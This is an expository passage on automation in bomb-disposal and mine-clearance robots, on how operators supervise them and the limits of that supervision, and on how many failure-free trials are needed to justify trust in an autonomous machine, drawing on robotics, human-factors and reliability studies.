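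The arm is harder to control. Johnston, Alberts and colleagues, in *Manipulator Autonomy for EOD Robots*, worked with the PackBot, whose arm has five joints. To push the gripper straight forward by hand, an operator has to turn several joints at once, at speeds that keep changing as the arm unfolds. Their first improvement, "fly the gripper", lets the operator push a joystick in the desired direction while a computer works out the joint speeds. If θ stands for the joint angles and v for the gripper's velocity, then

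v = J(θ) × (joint speeds)

where the matrix J describes how far the gripper moves, and in which direction, when each joint turns slightly. The computer needs the reverse, so it calculates

joint speeds = J⁺(θ) × v

with J⁺, the "pseudo-inverse" of J, and repeats this as the angles change. The operator still commands the movement continuously, so this is teleoperation with easier controls.

Click-and-go for the arm hands over more.

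1. The operator drives up to the object, and the robot's sensors build a three-dimensional model of the area.
2. The operator clicks on a point in the picture. Because the picture is flat, the click could refer to any point on a line running away from the viewer.
3. The software follows this line to the first surface in the model and selects the point where they meet. Anything farther along the line would be hidden from the operator anyway.
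4. The operator presses a "go to" button, and the gripper travels to the point.

This is supervisory control, and pressing the button authorizes the software to carry out one movement. A related function, "click and grasp", also plans how to grip an object.

"Drag for wire" is the clearest example of this division of labour, in which software controls the movement and a person interprets the result. A buried wire may lead from a bomb to the person waiting to set it off. The operator marks two points on the ground, and the robot drags its gripper along the line between them. Because the operator no longer has to steer, they can watch the video for a wire that catches or an object that shifts.

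The three-dimensional model also helps when the radio link is weak, because points and still pictures need less capacity than video. Once the operator has the model, the robot only has to send its position, and the operator can keep steering through gaps in the video. Verplank and Sheridan described predictor displays that helped with delay in much the same way.

Johnston and colleagues proposed letting the operator mark a return path on the model that the robot had built on its way out. If the link has failed completely, the robot has to start back without a command. It could do this by storing its positions on the way out and, after a set time without a signal, retracing them until contact returns. This is one of the easier drives to automate because the robot has already crossed that ground safely.

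But returning is a sensible fallback only if the gripper is empty. A robot that has picked up a suspicious package should not carry it back to the operator, and one holding a wire might pull it. It would be safer to set a different fallback for each step, such as returning during the drive out and holding still once the robot has touched the object.

### Letting operators choose the functions

The US Navy's bomb disposal technology division had many autonomous functions to choose from when it began its Cooperative Robotics programme in January 2007. *Cooperative robotics* (Del Signore, Czop and Hacker, 2008) describes how the division demonstrated autonomous functions to bomb technicians and held focus groups with them to work out what the robots should be able to do. Engineers then had to make those functions work on small robots in realistic surroundings before transferring them to robots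 in service. They also had to fit each function to the technicians' existing tactics, techniques and procedures.

Technicians were therefore involved before anyone had decided what to build, whereas ground operators had joined the work on Remote Agent only after its first prototype. The Navy's approach helps because technicians know which parts of the job are merely tedious and which need judgement. Keeping existing procedures also avoids reopening the question of who may decide to fire when a new function is added.

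The disadvantage is that the Navy wrote those procedures for teleoperated robots, so a function useful only with a different way of working, such as one technician supervising three robots, may never get past a focus group. Britain has taken a broader approach to mine clearance. In a notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government asked for new procedures along with new systems for a project called GARA (Ground Area Reconnaissance and Assurance).

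The same Navy division also designed a low-cost arm that could move to a selected point, travel a set distance, return to saved positions and repeat recorded movements. In *Low-cost semi-autonomous manipulation technique for explosive ordnance disposal robots*, Czop, Del Signore and Hacker (2008) expected these functions to reduce the operator's workload and time on target. Cost mattered because bombs destroy robots, and commercial models cost from about $40,000 to more than $150,000.

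Measured gains are much harder to find than expected ones. NREC says its system lowers workload, and Johnston and colleagues write that operators now rarely need to move single joints, but neither gives figures. The best available numbers come from a laboratory experiment outside bomb disposal, *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021), in which 18 people used three interfaces that gave a remote robot different amounts of autonomy. On a standard questionnaire, participants reported significantly lower workload with each of the two more autonomous interfaces than with the least autonomous one.

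However, workload did not differ significantly between those two, although one gave the robot clearly more time under its own control. Some automation helped these users, but adding more did not measurably reduce their workload further. This gives modest support to the Navy's choice of small functions, although the participants were not facing a real bomb. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) explores another way to help an overloaded or tired operator, in which either the operator or the robot can switch control between them.

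### When an adversary designs the task

Improvised bombs have no standard design, which gives technicians a better reason to limit automation than a dislike of complicated machines. In National World's video *New hi-tech robot dogs detect and defuse bomb threats*, a participant in a British trial says that "no two bombs are ever the same". This exaggerates, since bomb makers reuse designs that work, but a technician can't assume that the next device matches the last one. Software that has handled fifty pipe bombs may therefore be of little help with a device in a suitcase.

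The maker may also have built the device to kill the person who comes to disarm it. *The development of the British approach to IED disposal in Northern Ireland*, a thesis on improvised explosive devices (IEDs), analyses every incident in which a disposal operator died there and devotes a chapter to successful attacks on the teams. The British turned the lessons from these incidents into principles and rules for later operations. The rules were a kind of operating limit, but the opponent could study them too.

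Bomb disposal is the only one of these fields in which someone can design the hazard to defeat the robot's software. Sand on Mars can trap a rover, but it does not change in response to the rover's software. Suppose an automatic routine for lifting the lid of a box has worked 1,000 times. A bomb maker who learns about it can put a switch under the next lid. The earlier successes are then almost worthless as evidence, because the maker has deliberately chosen a case in which the routine fails. If every robot runs the same routine, the trick will work on all of them.

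Human technicians also follow drills that bomb makers can exploit. But a technician who becomes suspicious of a box that looks too easy to open can try something else, while a fixed routine will continue unless its designers anticipated that sign. Frequent retraining could help software keep up, but somebody still has to recognise the first example of a new trap, because the software has no recordings of it to learn from.

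Mistakes are also irreversible. A disruptor fires a jet of fluid or a projectile to break up a bomb, ideally before it can detonate, but a badly aimed shot may set it off. Even when only the robot is near the bomb, an explosion can wreck the building that the team came to protect.

This makes the boundary between moving and deciding less clear than the table suggests. Driving across an empty car park is only movement, but lifting a bag that has a tilt switch is also a decision about the explosive. The same arm function can be routine at the start of a mission and dangerous a few minutes later, so it makes sense for operators to approve each contact even if they let the software choose the gripper's path.

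Police may also need the device as evidence. Fingerprints, tape and the layout of a circuit can identify the maker or link one bomb to another. Blowing the device up where it lies is often the simplest way to make it harmless, but this destroys much of the evidence. A disruptor may preserve more of it, but it can fail. The right choice depends on who is nearby, how long a road can stay closed and how badly investigators need the parts. Better sensors would help inform this choice, but somebody still has to weigh the risk of damage to nearby houses against the chance of a conviction.

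### The British trials of 2025

In February 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence announced that its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) had tested several newer robots over four days. According to the government's release, reproduced in ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (2025), the robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected improvised bombs and fired disruptors at them. The release begins with "robot dogs that can defuse explosives", which could easily suggest more autonomy than it goes on to describe. Drones with AI looked for threats and people, partly to monitor the cordon around a bomb.

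The release uses "autonomously" for the doors but not for the disruptors. *Dogs of war*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, says that Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot could move quickly and put the disruptor in the ideal position. The disruptor was already in service, according to Army Recognition's *UK advances ground robotic trials for threat detection and bomb disposal*. The trial therefore put an existing tool on a new vehicle and automated some of the vehicle's movements.

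Opening a door took longer to automate than one might expect. Around 2013, the robotics executive Jorgen Pedersen predicted in Army Technology's *The long-term goal is to equip military robots with greater levels* that operators would "eventually" be able to order a robot to open a door. In the meantime, he expected them to give smaller commands, such as aligning the gripper with the doorknob. He also expected robots with humanlike arms to have supervised autonomy within a decade. A successful trial in 2025 fits the direction of his forecast, but he was too optimistic about how soon such functions would reach the field.

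Bomb disposal operators praised the technology and gave feedback for Dstl's next round of investment. Their role was similar to that of the Navy's focus groups. The trial is good evidence that the robots could do these tasks, but the release does not give the number of attempts or failures, so it tells us very little about how often they would succeed. In *Bomb Disposal*, the defence minister Pollard (2025) told Parliament that Dstl had held three more trials of land robots for bomb disposal by 19 December 2025, but he gave no results.

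### A disruptor is not an autonomous weapon

A robot dog that fires projectiles looks like an armed robot, so the rules for the two are easy to confuse. Rules on autonomous weapons concern machines that select and attack targets without further action by a person, which is roughly how the US Defense Department's 2023 directive defined them. Much of the debate is about whether a machine can distinguish soldiers from civilians, and who is responsible if it kills the wrong person.

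A technician who examines a bomb, aims a disruptor at it and gives the command to fire has personally selected and attacked the target. The target is also an object that threatens people. Human control has a different purpose here, which is to avoid setting off the bomb, falling into a trap, destroying evidence or hitting someone who has wandered into the line of fire.

Rules for autonomous weapons and rules for bomb disposal could therefore change independently, so agreeing that people should control lethal force does not settle how much of bomb disposal to automate. A government could ban autonomous weapons and still allow software to fire a disruptor at a well-known type of shell in an empty field. It could also permit some autonomous weapons while requiring a technician's approval for every shot at a bomb in a city.

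### Robots in service and the search for mines

The robots that armed forces bought in 2025 and 2026 were mostly still remote-controlled, like the Wheelbarrow. Britain has ordered 50 T4 robots from L3Harris to work beside the larger T7. *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, from DE&S, the defence ministry's purchasing agency, describes the T4's advanced controls, high-definition cameras and haptic feedback, which lets the operator feel some of what the gripper touches. It mentions no autonomous functions. British disposal teams attend thousands of call-outs a year, according to *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army*, so even small time savings could add up. In January 2026, *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions* (Fletcher, 2026) reported an American order for 34 T7s.

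Haptic feedback works badly with long delays, but over a short link it can improve the robot's work without taking any decision away from the operator.

Giving robots better hands may save more technicians than giving them better autonomy. Most bomb disposal robots have only one arm, and technicians still have to put on a protective suit and walk up to a device when the robot can't do the job. InternetUA's *Новий робот дозволяє саперам знешкоджувати вибухівку дистанційно* (2026) describes Roger, a two-armed humanoid that the American start-up Minerva Humanoids presented in October 2026. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls both of its hands, while software handles balance, navigation and recovery from falls. Minerva has demonstrated its technology at a NATO bomb disposal centre in Slovakia and planned the first commercial pilots for that autumn.

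Roger also shows why better teleoperation can require more automation. A person can steer a tracked vehicle with a joystick but can't keep a humanoid upright by commanding each joint in its legs. Pedersen similarly argued that ordinary game controllers were impractical for arms with more than seven joints or for two arms at once. The extra software lets a person do more of the delicate work from a distance.

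The case for automating the search is stronger in mine clearance. Mines and other unexploded munitions may contaminate up to 174,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, according to New Atlas. That area is too large to inspect through the camera of one slow robot. Factory-made mines also look much more alike than improvised bombs do, so software can recognise them more easily.

In November 2025 Dstl tested drones for the GARA project with 33 Engineer Regiment, a British bomb disposal and search unit. The Ministry of Defence's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* reports that the team placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions on varied ground. The drones sent their sensor data to Army operators, who used AI tools to find and identify the objects. Dstl also showed that it could quickly retrain the AI models to recognise new types of threat.

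Pollard (2026) wrote in *Unmanned Air Systems* in April that trained people keep control of decisions about identifying and neutralising explosives, and that the AI functions are separate from both the control of the drone and the disposal munitions. A wrong identification therefore cannot by itself steer the drone or set off a charge. This separation is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to check the software's answer, because it still works when the operator is careless. Perseverance's team similarly ran the rover's mapping software without letting it steer.

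The separation does not protect against a mine that the software misses. If operators look only at the objects it has marked, they cannot correct the mistake, and someone may later walk across the ground believing it is clear. The ministry's release does not give the number of replicas the tools missed or the number of harmless objects they marked. The number missed is more important for clearing land.

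Pollard also said that Britain had no formal programme to buy the drones in large numbers, although further trials were due in 2026. Another British project uses a plough to push mines aside, so they don't have to be identified individually. In December 2025 its prototype, WEEVIL, was a converted Warrior infantry vehicle with cameras and remote control, and Pollard described the project as still in its concept phase.

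## What happens to the operator who supervises

Once software moves a bomb disposal robot's gripper, the technician's job changes from steering it to watching it and taking over if something goes wrong. Miners, surgeons and flight controllers have gone through the same change, and their employers usually count the person watching as a safeguard.

A supervising operator can prevent harm only by noticing a failure, understanding it and acting in time, and missing any of these steps can cause an accident. The trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine was busy with one dozer and didn't notice another heading for an excavator. The staff who sent people to board two stopped trucks in Western Australia had misunderstood why the trucks had stopped. DART's operators could see that something was wrong but had no way to intervene.

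### The time condition

Supervision works as a safeguard only if

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < time to harm

Timing starts when the failure begins, even if nobody has noticed it. Action time includes any delay on the link and the time the machine takes to stop.

Suppose the undersea arm that fetches wrenches starts drifting towards a pipeline 1.2 metres away at 10 centimetres a second, so the operator has 12 seconds to stop it. (These numbers are illustrative.) An operator who is watching closely notices after 3 seconds, takes 5 to work out what is wrong and 2 to stop the arm, for a total of 10 seconds. If the operator is also watching three other arms and takes 6 seconds to notice, the total is 13 seconds and the arm hits the pipeline.

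An alarm could help the operator detect a fault sooner. Halving the arm's speed would double the time before it causes harm, and ROBODOC's designers made their robot slow for a similar reason. If stopping is always safe, the operator can also stop the arm before diagnosing the fault, so diagnosis no longer adds to the time needed to prevent harm. The operator of a spacecraft hovering 10 metres from another can't rely on this, because stopping may not be safe.

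Research on self-driving cars measures only part of the time needed to respond to a problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. This excludes the time the car takes to detect the problem, and the driver's first input may be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) quotes a requirement that the timing of warnings should account for how long the user needs to adjust to the extra work.

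### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument against relying on a supervisor comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator therefore keeps the hardest cases but loses the routine work that used to provide practice.

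The first physical skills operators lose are timing and judging how strongly to react. An operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target, then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. People usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation from an operator who is out of practice.

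Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't ensure they will notice, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Control software can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

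Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that do harm within seconds, and that engineers who can't provide one shouldn't build the plant if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Operators can prepare for slower failures by practising on simulators or taking manual control for a short period in each shift. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

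Bainbridge offered little new data. The argument is more convincing for skills that people use every day than for skills they never had. Some early automated plants did well partly because their supervisors had once run them by hand. The surgeons who took over when ROBODOC failed also had the advantage of having operated by hand.

### Better until it fails

Experiments have since tested parts of the argument. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the nickname: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

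In one of the 18 studies, Kaber, Onal and Endsley had students use a remote robot to handle simulated nuclear material at several levels of automation. When the automation failed, the students had to carry on by hand. The table shows how each outcome changed as automation increased. A value of +1 means the outcome rose at every step, −1 that it fell at every step, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

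| Outcome as automation increases | Average across studies | Nuclear-handling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | +0.32 |
| Manual performance after it fails | −0.34 | −0.41 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 | −0.78 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | −0.63 |

The students using the nuclear-handling robot gained less than average during normal operation and lost slightly more than average after a failure. Li, Wickens and colleagues tested a simulated space robotic arm and found an even sharper contrast between better routine performance and poorer awareness.

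These figures show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer can't use them to calculate how much slower an operator will be. The evidence on failures is also limited, because only nine of the 18 studies measured manual performance after a breakdown. Five of those nine found a decline.

The losses were much greater where automation went from informing people to choosing actions for them, with a correlation of −0.90 after failures, though that figure appears to rest on only two studies. If it holds up, the wrench arm's owner has more reason to worry about software that picks the grip than about software that highlights possible wrenches.

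Nearly all the participants were students or other novices, which led to a dispute about whether the result applies to professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a study in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their awareness improved. In a reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

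Wickens and colleagues had several objections to the simulator study. A valve in the plant failed, while the software that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. The awareness test covered which readings were important, but not their current values. The study had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

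The objection about the valve is the most important for robots. A supervisor has to cope with problems in the world, such as a wet road, and problems in the software, such as a wrong position estimate. Automation that keeps working may well help with the first kind, and the simulator study is some evidence that it does, but the study is hardly evidence about the second. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces, so a mine or hospital can't assume either that its professionals are immune or that they will do as badly as students.

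### Passing control back and forth

One possible remedy is to keep shifting work between person and machine, so that the operator is neither overloaded nor idle for long. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of automation that changes how much it does during a task. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations and the handling of failures by about 0.30, while workload fell by about 0.50. The estimates are rounded and the studies varied a lot, so they are best read as a sign of modest benefits. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, but two tested manual performance afterwards, and one of those found a slight decline.

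How a change of control affects the operator depends largely on what triggers it. Johnson found the weakest and least consistent benefits when the software took over because the operator was performing badly. Some operators found this stressful because they worried that they would lose control whenever they made a mistake.

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* describes a test of such an exchange, in which sixteen people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. The experimenters impaired the software's steering in one area by adding noise to the robot's laser scanner, and the operator's steering in another by setting a puzzle about rotated shapes. Either the operator or the software could switch between joystick and autonomous driving. The software switched if the robot's progress towards its goal fell far short of the expected progress, unless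 the robot was reversing, since that probably meant someone was already trying to free it.

People drove better, did better on the puzzles and reported less workload with this arrangement than when only they could switch. However, the same people had tested the older arrangement seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

In a second experiment, with a real robot, the operator and the software competed for control. Under the switching rule, the software can wrongly classify an operator who stops to look at something as stuck, because the operator is making no progress. Taking control away at that point would interrupt the operator's attempt to understand the situation.

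NASA researchers avoided this kind of conflict by deciding in advance who does what. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, describes a system in which each step of a spacecraft procedure is manual, automatic, or automatic after a person consents. Operators can change these settings before the procedure starts, within limits set by flight rules. The team tested the system on a simulated electrical fault on the International Space Station, where software could carry out some steps and people others. The test showed that the method works technically, but it didn't measure whether operators noticed or handled failures better. Still, a crew that normally leaves a step to software could occasionally set it to manual for practice, much as Bainbridge recommended.

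### Robots that ask for help

Recent experiments have tried to free the operator from watching the robot by having it ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 people, who supervised a Spot robot exploring outdoors while also checking its labels for objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot gave no alerts, and in another, it gave an alert after a fixed time without moving or covering new ground. In the third, a trained model triggered requests for help based on whether the robot seemed likely to recover alone and whether a person was likely to help.

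| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Fewer but better-timed alerts helped people explore more with less effort, although the difference in recovery time was not statistically significant. But a stuck robot usually loses time without doing damage. The model also learned to ask for help when it was likely to improve exploration. That is a poor rule for danger, because an operator needs to hear about a serious hazard even if the chance of fixing it is small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, discusses another system that asks for help, which ten people tested on simulated robots. That system estimates the risk that a task will fail,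 not the risk that somebody will get hurt, so the survey calls for separate physical safeguards.

Alarms that work in simulation can give false warnings on physical equipment. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. Its warning system caught at least 99.3% of failures in simulation. In physical models of the vessels, its risk estimate rose before failures, but it also often passed the warning threshold during successful runs. A surgeon who gets many false warnings may start to ignore them, or pull back a wire that was on course.

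People can also come to depend on a warning aid. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) found that participants in a simulated air traffic control task were worse at noticing a failure of the main automation when a simpler aid, which highlighted aircraft in possible conflict, also failed. Such an aid is therefore much less useful as a backup if the same fault can disable both it and the main automation.

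Intervening carries its own risk. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model supervised a robot, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. With the supervisor's help, the robot completed 35 of the 79 tasks it had failed alone for a known reason. But it also failed 11 tasks under supervision that it had completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In one case, the supervisor apparently told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using.

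### What to measure before relying on supervision

Many studies measure how much human work a system saves. *AURA* (2026), on city navigation, reports the share of time under human control and the number of takeovers, and some of its results assume that a person can take over instantly. Companies can use these figures to plan staffing, but the figures don't show whether a person would take over in time.

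*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) comes closer. Its 20 participants supervised a nursing robot in pairs, one remotely and one on site, and the researchers counted how often each pair resolved a failure within a time limit based on its urgency. But they started timing when an operator learned of the failure, which left out the time taken to detect it. A field should time from the start of the failure and compare the whole range of results with the time to harm. If harm comes after 12 seconds, operators could average 10 seconds while one in five takes 20 and responds too late.

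The tests should include failures that operators don't expect, during their normal workload and late in a quiet shift. Ten-minute sessions like Jiang and colleagues' are too short to test the half-hour limit on vigilance that Bainbridge described. Some tests should also disable the alarm or feed the operator plausible but false readings, because DART had that kind of fault.

Operators should then have to finish the job by hand. They should repeat the test after months of mostly watching, because a good result in the first week may reflect skills they learned before the automation arrived. The field also needs to count unnecessary and harmful interventions, because counting only the rescues would overstate how much supervisors help.

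If operators regularly respond too late to a particular failure, telling them to pay more attention is unlikely to help. The machine needs an automatic fallback for that failure, a lower speed, or a pause for approval before it does anything irreversible.

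## How much successful operation justifies the next step

A short calculation shows that a record as brief as SRT-H's eight operations on pig gallbladders, or Perseverance's two drives along routes drafted by Claude, rules out little, even though it is natural to want to give the machine more to do after such a record.

### The bound for a record without failures

Suppose a machine fails each trial with the same probability p, and no trial affects another. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

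(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is high, a perfect record takes a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would allow a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After eight operations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a robot's failure rate is 31%. A robot that fails that often would still have a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. The bound is 78% after two successful drives and about 1% after 300 trials without a failure.

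These are upper bounds. SRT-H may well fail much less often than 31% of the time, but eight operations are too few to show that. Each failure also raises the number of trials needed. With one failure in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 470 trials in total, with no further failure.

### What failure rate is tolerable

If a failed grasp by the undersea arm that fetches wrenches wastes ten minutes, then even a 31% failure rate means an average loss of only about three minutes per grasp, so eight successes are plenty to start using the function. If a failure instead means hitting a pipeline and doing $10 million of damage, a 1% failure rate means an average loss of $100,000 per grasp, and 300 successes are far too few. To get the average loss down to $100, the owner would need a failure rate of one in 100,000. Showing that by trials alone would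 take about 300,000 grasps without a failure.

The decision depends on whether a failure can be undone as well as how much damage it does. An owner can measure how often a robot arm drops wrenches by letting it work and counting the drops. Nobody can measure the rate of fatal errors in surgery that way, and a rover trial ends if the rover gets permanently stuck.

Engineers often combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the US military's version, which grades both a frequent loss of under $100,000 and a death so unlikely that it may never happen as "medium". The matrix is useful for sorting hazards, but someone still has to justify calling the death "improbable", and there are too few trials to do that.

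### Why 300 trials may count for fewer

The bound assumes that trials are independent, but they often aren't. Perseverance's visual odometry failed 34 times over 75 metres of featureless ground near the crater rim. At the average failure rate that Maimone and colleagues report, the expected number over that distance was about 0.14.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs that trigger a fault tend to arrive one after another, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions can get steadily worse. If a rover completes 300 drives, 30 on each of ten kinds of ground, and the kind of ground determines whether it succeeds, its team has tested only ten cases. Even if the team picked those ten at random, the rover could still fail on up to 26% of the kinds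 of ground it might meet.

Salako and Zhao also found that a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures, because isolated failures give some evidence that failures don't come in clusters, which a perfect record doesn't provide.

A record of successful operation counts for less when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of its record a self-driving car can keep when it moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In the paper's example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter trials without failure replaced only about 120 summer trials, even though conditions became easier and the software was unchanged. Perseverance moved to harder conditions when it went from the crater floor to the steep, loose rim, so its old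 record should have counted for even less.

A software update raises the same problem, since the old trials tested a different program. Western Australia's mining code deals with this by having companies trace each test result to a software version. But if every update resets the count, a team that updates monthly may never collect enough trials. It is reasonable to carry over some results when a change is small and well understood, although engineers can misjudge this, as DART's did when they thought lowering the gain was a small change.

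People usually give autonomous machines the easy cases first, which is sensible but makes their record overstate how well they would do on all cases. If SRT-H succeeded on every normal gallbladder and failed on the abnormal 10% that its developers left out, it could have a perfect record over any number of trials and still fail one patient in ten once it was used on everyone. To avoid this, its owner can either test it on a random sample of all the work it will do or allow it to do only the kind of work it was tested on.

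Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should. They show that logs recording only "failure", without the type, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Supervised trials have this problem whenever a person steps in, because nobody sees what the machine would have done next.

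### Deaths per hundred million miles

The rarer a harm is, the more operation it takes to show that a machine is safe enough. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much self-driving cars would need. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

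If autonomous cars sometimes kill people but are 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement. A hundred cars would take more than 500 years to drive that far. More common harms, such as injuries, are much easier to study. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

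Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

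Waymo nevertheless says, correctly, that it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of causing none. Waymo's roughly three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so at most about three were fatal, which is close to the number of deaths expected at the national rate. The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, but this means inferring one kind of harm from another.

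Waymo's record also has some of the weaknesses described above. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo reduces the problem of easy cases by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same parts of each city. It also pools the miles from all its software releases, on the grounds that splitting them would leave too few in each group. Pooling fairly measures the service's past performance, but it is weaker evidence about the next release.

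### How far ahead a record reaches

Evidence from before the trials can shorten them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which *Driving to Safety*'s 275 million miles fall to 69 million. The example requires the assessor to be 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. Most of the reduction comes from that belief, which must be well justified.

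Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, estimate only how much longer a machine can probably run without an accident, not its failure rate over its whole life. Suppose an assessor is 92% confident from the start that a mine's driverless trucks have no design fault that could cause an accident. After a year without accidents, the assessor can be 95% confident that the same fleet will run for another five years without one. If the assessor is only 50% confident at the start, the same year justifies 95% confidence in about ten more weeks.

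A record of successful operation supports confidence in a limited amount of future operating time, and a larger fleet uses up that time sooner. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, so its confidence extends only ten months ahead. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, its confidence always extends at least about 15 months ahead. This is a practical reason to expand in steps, and it helps determine how large the steps should be.

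To some extent, aviation already uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with the more than 62 million flights of the Airbus A320 series. The tests only had to support a prediction about the first six months with a few aircraft, since they could not have supported one about all of those flights. Safe operation in those months then supported a prediction about the next six.

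There are two objections to extending autonomy in this way. First, the initial confidence has to come from something other than the operating record, and engineers have been badly wrong about it before. Bishop and colleagues mention that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Second, the people near the machine bear the risk while the company collects its evidence, which is easier to defend in a closed mine with trained staff than on a public road.

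### What can supplement the count

Simulation can provide millions of trials, including trials of harmful events too rare to wait for in real operation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulator contains only what its builders put in, and DART's simulator treated a faulty speed measurement as perfect.

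Some tests mix simulation with reality. Hobbs and colleagues describe flying two satellites 50 kilometres apart while their software behaves as if they were one kilometre apart. The thrusters and orbits are real, and a mistake can't cause a collision. However, the sensors for the final approach have nothing nearby to detect.

**Fault injection** means causing faults on purpose to see how the machine responds. Remote Agent handled the false sensor readings its developers injected, but not a timing fault that nobody had thought to inject. The method also doesn't show how often a fault will occur in service.

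Hard operating limits reduce the damage from a failure, so the owner can tolerate a higher failure rate and needs fewer trials. Perseverance, for example, has a 20-metre cap on driving without visual odometry. A limit works only if the machine can detect when it has reached it. ROBODOC could not do this if the surgeon had misaligned the plan.

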